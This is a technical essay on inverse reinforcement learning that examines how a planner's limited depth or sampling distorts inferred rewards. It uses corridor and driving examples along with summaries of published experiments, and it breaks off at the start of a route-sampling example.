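# Planner-strength ablations as a test of why reward inference fails

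## Reward inference and its sources of error

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or reward inference, is the problem of recovering an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with a record of what a person or program (the demonstrator) did and searches for a reward function that would explain that behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications that include predicting taxi routes and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres.

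To check a candidate reward, the algorithm has to work out, by planning, how the demonstrator would act if that reward were the real one. Doing this exactly for every candidate is infeasible in a large environment, so the planning is approximate. If the inferred reward is wrong, the cause may be weak planning or a false assumption about the demonstrator, and these need different fixes. A planner-strength ablation is meant to distinguish the two by repeating the inference with a stronger planner and checking whether the inferred reward changes. The method has no established protocol, and most of the evidence on it comes from comparisons that researchers made for other purposes.

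### States, values and planners

Most work on IRL models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$ (positions on a road network, say), a set of actions $a$ (the turns available there), probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 five steps away counts for about 5.9 now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives each state either one fixed action or a probability for each available action.

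The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $s$ onward. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy these become $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The equation defines $Q^*$ in terms of itself. A planner is any procedure that solves it, exactly or approximately, for a given reward. Value iteration, the textbook method, starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. The values converge on $Q^*$ whatever the initial guess. Planners for larger problems approximate the solution by searching only a few steps ahead, averaging over a limited number of sampled futures, or stopping after a fixed number of iterations.

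IRL uses planners in two places. During inference, the inference planner predicts behaviour under each candidate reward. Afterwards, the evaluation planner acts on the inferred reward so that someone can judge how good that reward is. The ablation varies only the inference planner.

### The inference loop

Arora and Doshi condense many IRL methods into one template. The algorithm receives the demonstrations and the environment without its reward, and then

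1. proposes a reward function;
2. plans under that reward, which yields a predicted policy;
3. compares the predicted behaviour with the observed behaviour;
4. adjusts the reward to shrink the discrepancy, and goes back to step 2 until the discrepancy is small enough.

The reward usually has a restricted form, often a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$. For a road, the features might be its length and surface. Adjusting the reward then means adjusting the weights $w$.

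Step 3 needs a behaviour model, an assumed rule by which a reward produces behaviour. One could assume that the demonstrator always picks the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward altogether. The Boltzmann model, also called noisily optimal, is more forgiving. It makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$:

$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a')\big)}.$$

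The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If two actions have Q-values of 3 and 2, the better one has probability 0.5 at $\beta = 0$, 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 5$. Over a whole set of demonstrations $D$ the log-likelihood is

$$\log P(D\mid R) = \sum_i \Big[\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,a_i) - \log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,a')\big)\Big].$$

Some methods maximize this likelihood by gradient ascent, and Bayesian methods combine it with a prior over rewards. In both cases, the candidate reward affects the likelihood only through $Q^*_R$. If the planner returns some other $\hat{Q}$, the algorithm fits the reward that makes $\hat{Q}$ match the behaviour, and the likelihood has no term for the difference between $\hat{Q}$ and $Q^*_R$.

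The behaviour model also determines what an exact planner would have to compute. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider both the Boltzmann model and the closely related maximal causal entropy model, in which the demonstrator gives up some reward to keep its choices random. The maximal causal entropy model replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials), which gives a different Q-function. Switching models therefore changes the assumption about how the demonstrator behaves, even though in code it can look like a change of planner.

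Arora and Doshi note that step 2, solving the decision process, takes most of the time in each iteration, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) took 1.4 GPU-years to train their final model on a road network of 200 million states, even after compressing the graph and splitting it by region. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example, a branching tree in which a candidate reward may be on any leaf. Finding the leaf that the current candidate rewards means searching a tree that grows exponentially with its depth.

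So most algorithms only approximate step 2. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nested loops, which run a full reinforcement-learning procedure for every reward update, from single loops, which run only one or a few steps of policy improvement. Its own method avoids the loop by training a diffusion model to imitate the demonstrations, estimating Q-values from that model, and extracting a reward from the Q-values. Such a method has no inference planner, so a planner-strength ablation does not apply to it.

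### Five ways to a wrong reward

If the reward is wrong when the loop finishes, any of the following could be the cause, and in practice several usually act at once.

- Approximate planning. A planner that searches three steps ahead finds no value in a goal five steps away, so under the true reward it predicts aimless movement, and the fit shifts to some other reward.
- Misspecification, meaning that the behaviour model, the set of allowed rewards or the environment model is false. A driver runs into a road closure she had not heard of and turns back; an algorithm that assumes she knew about it infers a taste for detours.
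- Too few demonstrations. A driver who takes the river road on six mornings in ten will take it on all three recorded mornings about one time in five, and the preference then looks stronger than it is.
- Several rewards that fit equally well. Arora and Doshi mention the extreme case: a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour at all.
- An outer optimiser that stopped early. Barnes and colleagues start their reward models from hand-tuned route costs, and a run cut off after a few updates would return little more than those costs.

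Ambiguity between rewards is easy to confuse with misspecification, in which an assumption is false. Ambiguity remains even if every assumption is correct, and part of it is harmless because numerically different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate analyse the two separately. They find that, for the standard behaviour models, even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

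Planner strength is worth testing because reward inference may fail from a misspecified model of the person rather than from weak planning. Steinhardt and Evans discuss misspecification in an essay prompted by proposals to teach AI systems human values through IRL. They argue that an algorithm can be wrong about which actions are open to a person, what she knows, and her long-term plans. In one of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it to the last possible day. The algorithm infers how much she values finishing, with the cost of the work fixed at 1. After six days of waiting, a model that treats her as optimal apart from random noise becomes nearly certain that she values finishing less than the work costs her. When she does finish, its estimate ends up only slightly above where it began, because it now attributes the whole sequence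 to noise. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight immediate costs, never reaches the confident wrong conclusion. Exact planning is trivial with nine days and two choices a day, so more search would not have changed these results.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) provides a cleaner case from control theory. It studies controllers that replan at every step over a fixed window, in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where a known matrix equation gives the exact optimal plan. One fitting method models the replanning, while another wrongly treats the data as a single plan carried through to the end. The second method cannot reproduce even noise-free demonstrations, and its action error at new states is 0.33 when the horizon shrinks from 10 steps to 4,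 and 0.79 when it shrinks to 2. With 5% noise on the actions, its disadvantage nearly disappears (0.18 against 0.14 at 4 steps, 0.34 against 0.35 at 2), so noisy data can make a false planning assumption hard to detect.

Checking how well a reward predicts behaviour may not reveal that it is wrong, because predictive fit can favour the worse reward. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A predictor that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and a predictor with the correct goal but small flaws elsewhere may score lower. This is a good argument for comparing the rewards themselves.

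### The ablation and the two-term split

The ablation changes only the strength $k$ of the inference planner, where $k$ counts search depth, samples or iterations. The experimenter runs the loop at one value of $k$ to get a reward $R_k$, then raises $k$, runs the loop again and compares the rewards. She uses the same demonstrations, behaviour model, class of allowed rewards, environment model, prior (if any) and stopping rule for the outer optimiser in each run. A fixed time budget can accidentally make the optimiser stop after fewer updates, because a stronger planner takes longer per update, and the reward may then change for that reason alone.

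Write $R_{\text{exact}}$ for the reward that the same procedure would return with an exact planner, $R^*$ for the demonstrator's true reward, and $d$ for a distance between rewards. The triangle inequality gives

$$d(R_k, R^*) \;\le\; d(R_k, R_{\text{exact}}) + d(R_{\text{exact}}, R^*).$$

The term $d(R_k, R_{\text{exact}})$ is the approximation error. The term $d(R_{\text{exact}}, R^*)$ includes all other sources of error, such as misspecification, scarce demonstrations, ambiguity and unfinished optimisation, so a large value does not by itself show that the behaviour model is false. Skalse and Abate use pseudometrics for $d$, which obey the triangle inequality but allow a distance of zero between two different functions. This suits rewards that differ only in ways that never affect behaviour.

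The split is an upper bound, and errors can cancel. If the demonstrator was short-sighted and the behaviour model assumes otherwise, a shallow inference planner may land closer to $R^*$ than an exact one would. Rearranging the inequality gives a more useful statement:

$$\big|\,d(R_k,R^*) - d(R_{\text{exact}},R^*)\,\big| \;\le\; d(R_k,R_{\text{exact}}).$$

Switching to exact planning can improve or worsen the inferred reward by at most the approximation error, $d(R_k, R_{\text{exact}})$. More compute shrinks this error but doesn't change $d(R_{\text{exact}}, R^*)$, so if the approximation error is already small, the money is better spent on data or on a better model of the demonstrator.

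Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, came closest to showing both effects side by side, though they were testing whether an algorithm could learn a demonstrator's biases from data. This requires some extra assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward. They inferred rewards in random 14-by-14 grid mazes, using either a neural network that approximates planning in ten iterations or soft value iteration, which they treat as the exact planner. They then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plan obtained.

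| Actual demonstrator | Assumed demonstrator | Inference planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | Approximate | 87.3% |
| Optimal | Optimal | Exact | 98.1% |
| Boltzmann | Optimal | Approximate | 8.5% |
| Boltzmann | Optimal | Exact | 8.7% |
| Boltzmann | Boltzmann | Approximate | 90.7% |

Exact planning recovered most of the loss when the assumption was right. It made no difference when the assumption was wrong, and the weak planner with the right assumption did about ten times better. These scores measure reward obtained, though, and two quite different reward functions can earn the same score. Replacing a trained network with soft value iteration also changes more than planner strength. The same experiments support the warning about predictive fit. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner produced the best reward but the worst predictions of the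 demonstrator's actions in altered mazes. It predicted 25.7% of them correctly, compared with 61.3% for the network trained to plan optimally.

Changing a single setting can also alter both planner strength and the behaviour model. The algorithm of Barnes and colleagues spreads probability over all paths up to a horizon of $H$ steps, and beyond that it assumes the driver follows the single highest-reward path. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full-horizon method. A shorter horizon makes the planner weaker, but it also changes what the algorithm assumes about drivers. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the changed assumption explains the gain in accuracy, since people may consider all the nearby options and approximate the rest. They compared route accuracy across horizons but did not measure how much the inferred rewards changed.

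Standard IRL assumes that people plan over the full horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each person a limited foresight that varies with the situation. The share of actions predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647 for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 0.629 to 0.718 for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The short horizon in that model is a claim about how far ahead a person plans, whereas in a planner-strength ablation it must be only a limit on the computation. An experimenter who has not decided beforehand which of these $k$ represents will not be able to interpret a change in the reward.

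## How a shallow planner's limits enter the inferred reward

Suppose a driver turns into a slow side street because it leads to a motorway ten minutes away. If the planner used for inference searches only two minutes ahead, its search does not reach the motorway, so fitting a reward to her turn assigns some reward to the side street itself. This reward may predict her turns very well even though it is wrong about what she values.

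A planner of depth $h$ counts the rewards of the next $h$ moves and nothing after them. If $r(s')$ is the reward for entering state $s'$, it computes

$$Q^h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s')+\gamma V^{h-1}(s')\big],\qquad V^h(s)=\max_a Q^h(s,a),\qquad V^0(s)=0.$$

As $h$ grows, $Q^h$ approaches $Q^*$. In the derivation below, the demonstrator plans with the full $Q^*$ and chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule. The behaviour model uses the same rule and the correct $\beta$, so its only error is the planner's depth.

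### Looking one step ahead

If moves are deterministic, action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a single next state $s'$. The demonstrator's Q-value for that action, and the one-step planner's Q-value under a candidate reward $\hat r$, are

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s')+\gamma V^*(s'),\qquad Q^1_{\hat r}(s,a)=\hat r(s').$$

Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in the same state. The planner therefore predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly if

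$$\hat r(s')=r(s')+\gamma V^*(s')+c.$$

The constant $c$ must be the same for every possible next state of $s$. Two states that share a possible next state must also share $c$, so if such overlaps link the whole environment, there is only one constant. With enough demonstrations, the likelihood is highest when the predicted choice frequencies match the actual ones, so the algorithm returns this reward. The formula also fits perfectly when moves have random outcomes, because averaging $r(s')+\gamma V^*(s')$ over the possible next states gives $Q^*(s,a)$.

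So with a one-step planner, the inferred reward has to contain the demonstrator's entire view of the future. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point in reverse: anyone who already had $V^*$ could use it as the reward and act greedily, which would make planning trivial.

### A five-state corridor

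Suppose a demonstrator can move left or right along a corridor of five states. Entering state 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives any reward, and $\gamma=0.9$. Moving left in state 1 leaves the demonstrator where she is.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward for entering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $V^*$ | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0 |
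| Reward inferred at depth 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The last row is $r(s')+0.9\,V^*(s')$ with $c=0$. For example, its value for state 3 is $0+0.9\times0.9=0.81$. A single constant is enough here because the wall at state 1 allows a stay-put move. Without it, every move would go between an odd state and an even one, and the odd and even states could have different constants.

At depth 1, the true reward fits the demonstrator's choices poorly. With $\beta=10$, the demonstrator moves right 67% of the time in state 1, 82% in state 2, 85% in state 3 and 87% in state 4. A one-step planner with the true reward would move right 50% of the time in the first three states and almost always in state 4. With the inferred reward, it matches all four percentages.

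With the true reward, a depth-5 planner reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly. Depth 4 is enough to find the best move from every state, but a noisy demonstrator also makes bad moves, and their probability depends on how bad they are. Moving left in state 1 wastes a turn and leaves four moves to go, so a planner must look five steps ahead to find its true value of 0.656, and a four-step planner values it at 0.

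Now give the one-step reward to an evaluation planner with unlimited depth. From state 4, finishing is worth 1. Moving between states 3 and 4 forever is worth

$$\frac{0.81+0.9\times0.90}{1-0.9^2}\approx 8.53,$$

so the agent never finishes. The reward predicted every choice of a demonstrator who was heading for state 5, and an agent that optimises it properly stays away from state 5.

The one-step fit does not determine the constant $c$, but $c$ affects whether finishing is better than looping. Subtracting more than about 0.84 from every entry makes finishing better again. A weak prior centred on zero would subtract the average, 0.819, which is not quite enough. Subtracting $V^*(s)$, the value of the state the agent leaves, would also remove the loop, because this is potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. But $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action in $s$, so a one-step planner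 makes the same predictions with or without it, and a reward that depends only on the state entered cannot include it.

Robotics systems often infer a reward with one planner and use it with another. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) write in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* that the dominant approach to continuous control from demonstrations is to learn a reward with IRL and then give it to a separate real-time planner. Some of the navigation systems they cite use the same planning algorithm for both steps but configure it differently for deployment.

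A related failure occurs with rewards learned from human preference labels. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used a sampling planner to optimize such rewards on simulated robot tasks. Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the rewards still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out labels correctly. With human labels, the robot opened a drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the imitation policy that the planner's search started from had opened it in 10 of 10. Harder search there exploits errors in the learned reward, whereas the corridor reward is exactly right for the planner that produced it. In both cases, though, good predictions did not show what a stronger planner would do.

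### The horizon experiments of MacGlashan and Littman

MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), built an IRL algorithm with a deliberately short planning horizon. They wanted a middle ground between imitation, which copies actions without planning, and full IRL, whose planning can take too much computation. Their planner searches $h$ steps ahead, takes one action, and searches $h$ steps again from the new state. They fit the reward by gradient ascent on the Boltzmann likelihood. They also state the one-step result above in words, saying that if the demonstrator is solving a long task and the horizon is 1, a reward with the same structure as the value function reproduces the behaviour. With a horizon of 0, the reward scores actions directly and may come to resemble the Q-function.

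MacGlashan and Littman's main test is a 30-by-30 grid with coloured cells. The demonstrator's reward is 1 for a blue cell, −10 for red, green or purple, and 0 for yellow or empty. They gave the algorithm four optimal routes and ran it for ten gradient steps. They then tested the result from two new starting points, and once from a familiar starting point with the blue cell moved. The table gives the number of obstacles hit on the way to the goal. The decision tree is an ordinary classifier that imitates the demonstrated moves.

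| Method | New start 1 | New start 2 | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 4 | never arrived | 0.27 s |
| Horizon 0 | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.40 s |
| Horizon 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| Horizon 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| Horizon 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

A single step of lookahead was enough to reach the goal every time, and longer horizons avoided more of the obstacles. The picture of the reward inferred at horizon 6 is the most useful result for this report's question. The true reward, which generated the routes, is a few isolated spikes, while its value function slopes smoothly towards the goal. The inferred reward also slopes smoothly, and MacGlashan and Littman point out that it looks more like the value function than like the true reward.

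The features available to the reward changed along with the horizon. At horizon 45 the reward could use five features, one for each cell colour. At the shorter horizons it could also use the distance to the nearest cell of each colour, for a total of ten. A reward built only from cell colours must give all empty cells the same value, so the horizon-45 run could not have produced a smooth slope even if its planner had been poor. Some of the slope at horizon 6 may be there because the distance features made it easy to express. Giving the short-horizon planner those features was sensible, since it would have had no way to find a distant goal without them. But because the features and the horizon changed together, we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference between the rewards came from planning depth.

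The distance features may also explain the rewards inferred at the obstacles. They count steps without regard to obstacles, whereas the true value function accounts for detours around the −10 cells. Inference with the one-step planner therefore could not have recovered $r+\gamma V^*$ exactly, even with unlimited data.

The other two tasks keep the state features fixed as the horizon grows, but MacGlashan and Littman mostly report performance on them. In mountain car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. From a good demonstration, the car needed 107 steps at horizon 0, 134 at horizon 1 and 139 at horizon 4. A second demonstration started high on the back slope and never showed the rocking. From this one, the car failed to get out at horizon 0 but took 147 steps at horizon 1 and 141 at horizon 4. The horizon-1 reward from this demonstration favours the back of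 the valley at low speed, because that is where the demonstrated car was slowest. The car has to back up before it can get out, so this reward favours a step towards the goal rather than the goal itself.

In a lunar landing game, the longer horizon helped much more. From a start far from the landing pad, the lander needed 242 steps at horizon 1, 115 at horizon 3 and 72 at horizon 5. Training time rose from 1.67 to 29.5 seconds.

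*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) later scaled the approach up to simulated robots, using a neural network as the cost function (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a 1,000-step task, the final return was about 1,100 with a horizon of 5, 3,072 with 20 and 3,083 with 100. The demonstrator averaged about 3,222 without noise. At horizon 5, the fitted cost clearly did not make up for the missing depth, although the one-step formula suggests that a sufficiently flexible cost could make up for a lot of it. Because the ablation reports only returns, we can't tell whether the network could not represent the right cost or the training did not find it. Xu and colleagues warn that their local planning may tie the learned cost to the optimiser, and they leave its transfer to other optimisers for future work.

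The horizon's two effects on performance are hard to separate in results like these. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the horizon affects performance directly, through the policy, and indirectly, through the reward estimate. This is one way an intermediate horizon can perform best.

### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Designers of artificial agents sometimes produce the same distortion on purpose. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that an agent with limited computation often does better, by its designer's own standard, with a reward that differs from the designer's. The designer knows the true reward and the planner's limits, and looks for the reward that makes this planner behave well. In IRL, the algorithm is given the good behaviour and looks for the reward that makes its planner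 reproduce it. If the demonstrator was optimal, both searches look for much the same thing, a reward that makes up for what the planner lacks.

In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3-by-3 grid. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten, and the bird can need up to eight steps of lookahead to plan a path to the worm. Sorg and colleagues varied the planning depth from 0 to 9. At each depth, they searched for the best weighted sum of two features: whether the bird had just eaten, and how long ago it last took the same action in the same place.

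At depth 0 the bird moves at random, so no reward can help it, and at depth 8 and above the designer's reward is already optimal. In between, the substitute reward helped a great deal, and at some depths it did at least as well as planning two steps deeper with the designer's reward. This is close to a planner-strength ablation that ends with an exact planner. But the experiment measured how many worms the bird ate, so it doesn't show how the reward weights changed with depth.

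The substitute reward in this experiment gives the bird a bonus for actions it hasn't tried lately, which is nothing like a value function. A bird that cannot find the worm within its search depth has no idea which way to go, and the bonus keeps it from wandering over the same ground. How a reward makes up for missing foresight depends on the available features. An IRL algorithm with the same two features and a shallow planner could easily infer that an ordinary bird enjoys variety.

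The second experiment in the same paper shows that such a bonus does not always indicate shallow planning. The bird plans to effectively unlimited depth but can see the worm only when standing on it. The best reward puts a weight of 0.989 on variety and 0.147 on eating. It yields 0.0745 worms per step, compared with almost none for the designer's reward and 0.1153 for an agent that keeps track of where the worm might be. More depth would not make the bonus disappear, because the bird's planning model is wrong about what the bird can observe.

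Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, work out what the reward must supply when depth is the planner's only limit. Chess programs traditionally handle limited depth by adding an estimated value to the positions where the search stops. If that estimate is $V^*$, it fully corrects a finite search, and no change to the reward can do better. They also prove that every such estimate has an equivalent change to the reward. So for a planner limited only by depth, the full correction is $V^*$ at any depth, as in the one-step derivation. Like MacGlashan and Littman, they fit rewards by following the gradient through a Boltzmann choice over finite-depth Q-values, but they maximise the designer's return rather than the likelihood of demonstrations.

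Compensating for a planner's short horizon can produce an odd cost function even in a realistic setting, as a driving simulation in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) shows. A car is stuck behind a slower one, and the true cost penalises collisions, leaving the road, driving on lane lines and going below a target speed. Changing lanes is the right decision over the full 15 steps, but the planner looks only 5 steps ahead. Over those 5 steps, the penalty for crossing the line outweighs the benefit, so the car slows down and stays in its lane. Jain and colleagues searched for a substitute cost that would make this planner drive well, and the best one cut the true cost by 86%. It penalises the car for being in the centre of its lane. The true cost has no such penalty, so anyone who read the substitute as a description of good driving would conclude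 that good drivers dislike the middle of the lane.

They tuned and tested this cost on a single starting situation, so the 86% is best read as an illustration. In other scenarios, their substitute costs compensated for a search that gets stuck in local optima, for wind that the planner's model ignores, and for the planner's failure to anticipate that it will replan. They also observe that some cost function can always make a limited planner behave optimally, as long as the class of costs is unrestricted and the planner's local search converges. In IRL, a good fit with a flexible enough reward is therefore very weak evidence that the inference planner was strong enough. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) applied reward design to Atari games, where the tree search is limited in depth and samples.

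### Putting the foresight somewhere else

If the inferred reward includes foresight because the planner lacks it, one remedy is to supply the foresight separately. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) describes the control-theory version. If the cost of the final state is $V^*$, a search of one or more steps gives the same answer as an infinite search, provided that the search, the final cost and $V^*$ all use the same discount factor. In practice, only an estimate of $V^*$ is available, but a few steps of search correct much of its error.

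Han and colleagues train a value function alongside the reward, and a short-horizon planner adds that value to the end of each candidate plan. In a simulated driving task, the planner planned at most 3 metres ahead, while the task could be up to 15 times longer. After training on four demonstrations, the agent reached the goal from many places the demonstrations didn't cover. A policy trained by a comparable method without a planner did so from far fewer.

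That experiment measures where the car ends up, so it doesn't show that the value function kept foresight out of the reward. But the value function does complicate the ablation, because planner strength then depends on the quality of the value estimate as well as the number of steps. With a good estimate, extra steps change very little. An experimenter who varied only the horizon could see a stable reward while the value estimate was still poor.

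*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) avoids the problem in a different way. It cuts the demonstrations into short segments and requires the planner to end each one exactly where the person did. Any piece of an optimal path is also optimal between its two ends, so the planner can reproduce a segment without a model of why the person was heading to its end point. The paper reports that fixing the end point makes a key difference to the learned parameters, compared with an ordinary finite horizon. The method suits penalties that build up along the way, such as effort, but is much less useful for finding goals. In the corridor, there is only one way to get from state 2 to state 4 in two moves, so that segment contains no information about the reward.

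### Reward should leave the path as depth grows

If the planner's limited foresight is why the inferred reward is spread along the path, deeper planning should remove that spread. We can see how by solving the corridor at every planning depth. Each row below gives a reward function that exactly reproduces all the demonstrator's choice probabilities at that depth, with the reward for entering state 5 fixed at 1.

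| Planner depth | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Total on states 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0 | 0.810 | 0 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.215 | 0.296 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total reward on the path falls with each increase in depth, but the individual entries don't all fall steadily. At depth 2, the 0.81 on state 3 substitutes for the goal two moves beyond it, and no reward is needed on states 2 and 4. State 2 has some reward again at depth 3, then none at greater depths. An experimenter who tracked only state 2 could easily misread the trend, so it is better to track the total or the share of reward on the goal.

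Even a small remainder can keep an unlimited planner from finishing. At depth 4 only 0.19 is left, all of it on state 1. An unlimited planner that starts in state 4, next to the goal, would still walk back to state 1 and push against the wall forever, because that is worth 1.55 and finishing is worth 1. It would finish under only the last of the five rewards in the table.

Other rewards also fit. At depth 5, a penalty of 0.1 for entering any of states 1 to 4, with nothing for state 5, predicts the same choices as the true reward. It also leads an unlimited planner straight to the goal. Reward on the path at full depth therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, and two runs can differ in this harmless way even if the planner was strong enough in both.

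MacGlashan and Littman's grid would be a good larger problem in which to look for the pattern. With all ten features available at horizons 1, 6 and 45, the weight on distance to the nearest blue cell should shrink as the horizon grows, and the weight on the blue cell itself should account for more of the behaviour. MacGlashan and Littman used four demonstrated routes, which may be too few to determine ten weights even with a 45-step planner, so the test would need more.

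## How too few samples distort the inferred reward

A planner that looks far enough ahead can still distort the inferred reward if it simulates too few of the possible trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions).

Bayesian IRL also draws samples of rewards. It produces a posterior, a probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations, and usually represents it by a large collection of sampled rewards. Sampling more rewards describes the posterior more precisely but doesn't improve the planner's prediction for each reward. Only the simulated trajectories count towards planner strength. The number of demonstrations is separate from the number of sampled rewards and the number of simulated trajectories. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives how the reward error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

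### Why sampling overstates the likelihood

The maximum-entropy model is a relative of the Boltzmann model that assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of single actions. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to $\exp r(\tau)$, where $r(\tau)$ is its total reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which one demonstrated trajectory has the log-likelihood

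$$\log P(\tau\mid r)=r(\tau)-\log Z,\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}\exp r(\tau').$$

The term $r(\tau)$ improves the fit when the demonstrated trajectory has a high reward. The term $-\log Z$ penalizes reward on any trajectory the demonstrator could have taken, because $Z$ sums over all of them.

That sum usually has far too many terms to compute. Importance sampling estimates it by drawing $n$ trajectories from some proposal distribution $q$ and averaging their importance weights (unrelated to the feature weights that also go by the letter $w$):

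$$\hat Z=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp r(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the trajectories that the sampler favours. As long as $q$ can produce every trajectory, $\hat Z$ is right on average. But the likelihood uses $\log\hat Z$, and the logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$E[\log\hat Z]\;\le\;\log E[\hat Z]=\log Z.$$

For example, if the estimate is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, its average is 2, but the average of its logarithm is 0.55, which is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

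To get the size of the bias, write $\hat Z=Z(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ has mean zero and variance $\mathrm{Var}(w)/(nZ^2)$. Since $\log(1+\delta)\approx\delta-\delta^2/2$,

$$E[\log\hat Z]-\log Z\;\approx\;-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{2nZ^2}.$$

The estimated log-likelihood is therefore too high on average, and doubling the samples halves the error. The error does harm only because it differs between rewards. $\mathrm{Var}(w)/Z^2$ is largest for rewards that favour trajectories the sampler rarely draws, so an algorithm that maximises the estimated likelihood will be biased towards those rewards.

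Block and Shetty (2026) work out how many samples such an estimate needs in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*. By their definitions, $\mathrm{Var}(w)/Z^2$ is the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the distribution the reward predicts and the proposal $q$, which measures how poorly $q$ covers that distribution. When $\chi^2$ is finite, on the order of $\chi^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate $Z$ to within relative error $\varepsilon$. If $q$ never produces any of the trajectories that the reward predicts, no finite number of samples is enough.

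Long trajectories make good coverage difficult because small mismatches multiply. Suppose the divergence between the sampler's choices and the predicted ones is 0.1 at each step, and the steps are independent. The divergence over $T$ steps is then $1.1^T-1$, which is 1.6 for 10 steps and about 13,800 for 100.

### A route that the sampler misses

Over 100 working days, a driver took the river road 60 times, the high street 40 times, and never the mountain pass. The algorithm starts each route's reward at zero and estimates $Z$ by summing $\exp r$ over the distinct routes in its sample. Its sampler proposes the pass with probability 0.01 and the other two routes about equally often.

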